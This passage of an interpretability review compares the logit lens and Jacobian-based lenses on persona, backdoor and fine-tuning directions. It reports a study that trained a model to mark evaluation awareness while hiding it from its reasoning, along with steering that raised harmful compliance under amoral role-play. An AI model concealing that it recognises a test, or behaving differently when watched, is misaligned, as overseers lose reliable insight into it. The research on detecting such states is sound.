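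The logit lens gave nothing interpretable in any language. The top tokens for English included "-pill", a Dutch word for "to make" and a Chinese phrase meaning "comprehensively advance". The J-lens did better. In 30 of the 31 languages, the first vector that gradient pursuit chose belonged to "recommendations", "policies", "activities", "actions" or "subsidies". The full rankings were messier, as these examples from layer 32 show:

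| Language | First choice of gradient pursuit | Highest-ranked token | Lowest-ranked token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | recommendations | recommendations | Chinese for "eternal" |
| German | recommendations | Activities | Chinese for "eternal" |
| Thai | recommendations | recommendations | Erotische |
| Burmese | actions | an invisible hyphen | Erotische |
| Chinese | mitig | erotik | really |

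The direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers told the model to play an amoral character and gave it harmful requests, it gave clear, useful help 51% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end reduced this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. The direction therefore has a demonstrated effect, although its logit lens projection is unreadable and its J-lens projection is partly readable.

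The readable part may reflect how the assistant answers these particular questions rather than the persona itself. The 50 questions are requests for advice, opinions on policy and ways to help communities. An assistant answering them in its own voice probably writes "recommendations" and "policies" more often than one playing an alien or a shaman. Repeating the experiment with different questions would test this explanation.

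The 31 lists are also not independent. The non-English directions have an average cosine of 0.74 with the English one, so we should expect similar lists. "Erotische" was among the ten lowest-ranked tokens in 28 languages, but the lens may rank that token low for many other directions too. Lists for random directions could settle this, but the researchers don't report any.

SAE latents give some independent support, because their descriptions come from the inputs that activate them and don't depend on the lens. Among the latents best aligned with the assistant end, the most widely shared one responds to encyclopaedic text that explains what something is for. In 24 languages, the role-playing end aligned with a latent that responds to poetic, emotional language, which fits "eternal" rather well.

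### Directions left by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning provides directions whose meaning researchers know in advance, because they chose what to train. *The Model Organism Lottery* applied both lenses to the activation differences from its fine-tuned models, but the results are little evidence of which lens is better, because each score in its main comparison is the best of three layers, including the last, where the lenses are identical by construction. If a model's trait was clearest at the last layer, the two scores would match regardless of how well the J-lens performed at layer 7.

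Within each group of models, the study's researchers adjusted the training so that the trait appeared in the outputs about equally often, whatever the training method, but the token readouts still differed widely. They also trained "student" models on the outputs of the first set. The students expressed the traits about as often as their teachers, yet both lenses tended to reveal much less about the students. A direction's readability evidently depends on how the model was trained to produce the behaviour, so an unreadable token list doesn't mean the effect is weak.

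Petrowitsch and colleagues compared lenses more directly on Qwen3.5-4B, using two sets of directions. They derived the first set from the change in the model's weights, taking the directions that the fine-tuned layers write most strongly into the residual stream. They derived the second from average activation differences. They scored each lens by how high it ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour, across 12 combinations of backdoor and training method.

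They also tested a refinement, the J++-lens. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and takes a weighted combination of the eight matrices. They chose the weights so that the lens reveals the intermediate steps of questions with known answers. The J++-lens also changes the backward calculation to reduce noise.

| Directions | J-lens compared with logit lens | J++-lens compared with logit lens |
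|---|---|---|
| Weight changes | Better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but rarely a better combined rank | Better in all 12 |
| Activation differences | Mixed | Mixed |

With the J++-lens, a word naming the behaviour was among the first ten tokens for the weight changes in 11 of the 12 settings. This is a strong result for unlabelled directions, although scoring it requires knowing the right word beforehand. The worry about trained maps applies slightly to the J++-lens, because its weights depend on labelled examples. But training sets only eight numbers per layer, whereas a tuned lens for the same model would learn millions.

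The J-lens improved the ranks within single layers but rarely the combined rank, because it pushed the same unrelated tokens upwards at many layers. This could happen if J_ℓ stretches some axes much more than others. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given axis. If J_ℓ stretches one axis 64 times as much as all the others, that axis will account for about half of the squared length of J_ℓ d for a typical random d. The tokens aligned with that axis would then appear in many lists. Any baseline for a J-lens list must therefore use the same J_ℓ.

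### The J-lens on GPT-2

An amateur replication on GPT-2 compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 new prompts, measuring how high each ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smallest model and at 22 of 23 in the next size up (355 million parameters), where the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. In the smallest model, the logit lens typically ranked the token between 1st and 43rd. The J-lens ranked it in the thousands at early layers and reached ranks of 5 to 38 only in the last two.

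The J-lens was fitted on 30 text sequences, compared with a thousand prompts in the original, but refitting it on 150 sequences barely changed the result. Each sequence supplies a complete Jacobian at every position, so the J-lens needs far fewer texts than a trained map would, and Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results held when the number of contexts changed. Skipping the first positions of each text mattered much more. With none skipped, the average rank at early layers was about 8,300. Skipping 16, as the released code does, improved it to about 1,900, and skipping 32 improved it to about 400, but the J-lens still lost the comparison at every layer.

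A better objection concerns the metric. A next-token test gives a lens a higher score for predicting the output at earlier layers, but the J-lens is meant to show what the model could say at some point, including concepts that it never writes. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Claude copies a sentence containing "crookedly" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens shows "orange" across a range of layers and switches to the rest of the word, "edly", only near the final layer. A next-token test would count "orange" as a failure at all of those layers.

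A second test in the replication comes closer to this purpose. At one layer of the smallest model, it measured the probability that each lens assigned to the next five tokens of the text. The J-lens assigned them probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. The test still covers only words that soon appear, so it doesn't measure how well either lens detects unspoken concepts.

Neither objection explains the J-lens's poor results in the later layers. In the refitted version, it still ranked the predicted token about 400th at the ninth of the 11 layers, where the two lenses should be converging. GPT-2 may be a poor test subject, because the logit lens works unusually well on it and its few outlier entries could distort an average Jacobian. The Qwen results suggest that the J-lens can help in larger open models, but they use other measures and don't overturn the GPT-2 result.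 A better test would use questions with a known intermediate step, like those used to fit the J++-lens, and count how often each lens shows that step on questions it wasn't fitted to.

The replication also showed that a lens can get a respectable median rank by always predicting common tokens. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ made the J-lens win at 7 of the 11 layers, but its top prediction across all 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

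### A test on unspoken recognition

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether a J-lens can detect something a model has recognised but doesn't mention. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer when it recognised that it was being evaluated, and to leave this recognition out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. For the J-lens, they added up the probability it gave to lists of words about evaluation and deployment, and combined the totals in 22 ways. They compared the resulting scores with ten linear probes and an activation oracle. They built every method on the original model, so none was trained to predict the sign.

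The best version of each method scored as follows just before the model began its reasoning (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance):

| Test set | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

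The J-lens did slightly better than the probes, but all three were close to chance on Triggers, and the researchers conclude that none is reliable. These scores are probably too high, because they come from the best of many versions. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign almost perfectly.

The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model wrote that a question looked like a test item, but not on those where it wrote that someone might be testing its intentions. A model could recognise a quiz format without activating any words about evaluation, in which case no single-token lens would find such words. The result therefore doesn't show that the lens missed something that was there.

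Without its extra training, the activation oracle works much like Patchscopes, in that the ordinary model answers a question about an inserted activation. The median score for the same question fell from 0.63 to 0.36, which is worse than chance. With the question and layer that worked best for it, the version without extra training reached 0.58. When an ordinary model is asked what an activation contains, its answer can therefore depend more on the question's wording than on the activation.

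One of the ten probe directions came from the difference between prompts that announced an evaluation and prompts that announced real use. Its median score as a predictor was only 0.49, but it was the most effective direction for steering. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers without steering, 41% after steering towards evaluation, and 0.2% after steering the other way. Steering with a direction can evidently make a behaviour much more or less common even when the direction is useless for predicting when the behaviour will occur.

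### What a corrected list would add for the importance probes

No one has yet reported applying a corrected lens to the importance probes. A researcher could multiply the mean difference between important and removable steps by J_ℓ before projecting it onto the output vocabulary, and apply the same lens to the earlier baselines (shuffled labels and a country the model is about to name).

If words such as "therefore" or "key" topped the list only for the real labels, the logit lens would have been the wrong test. The list would also carry some causal information, which a logit lens list for a middle layer largely lacks. The mean difference describes how activations actually vary with importance, and J_ℓ estimates the average effect of that variation on the output. The researcher could then test this prediction by steering. The list wouldn't show that the words describe importance itself, because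 the two groups of steps may differ in other ways.

Suppose instead that the lens shows the country clearly but still gives nonsense for importance. The importance direction might have no effect, or its effects might vary between contexts and cancel in the average. To partly separate these cases, the researcher can multiply the mean difference by each text's own Jacobian and compare the typical length of the results with the length she gets from the averaged J_ℓ. If both lengths are no larger than for shuffled labels, small changes along the direction have no special effect on the final vector. If the individual results are long but the averaged one is short, later layers respond to the direction in a way that depends on the text, and no fixed list of tokens could describe their response.
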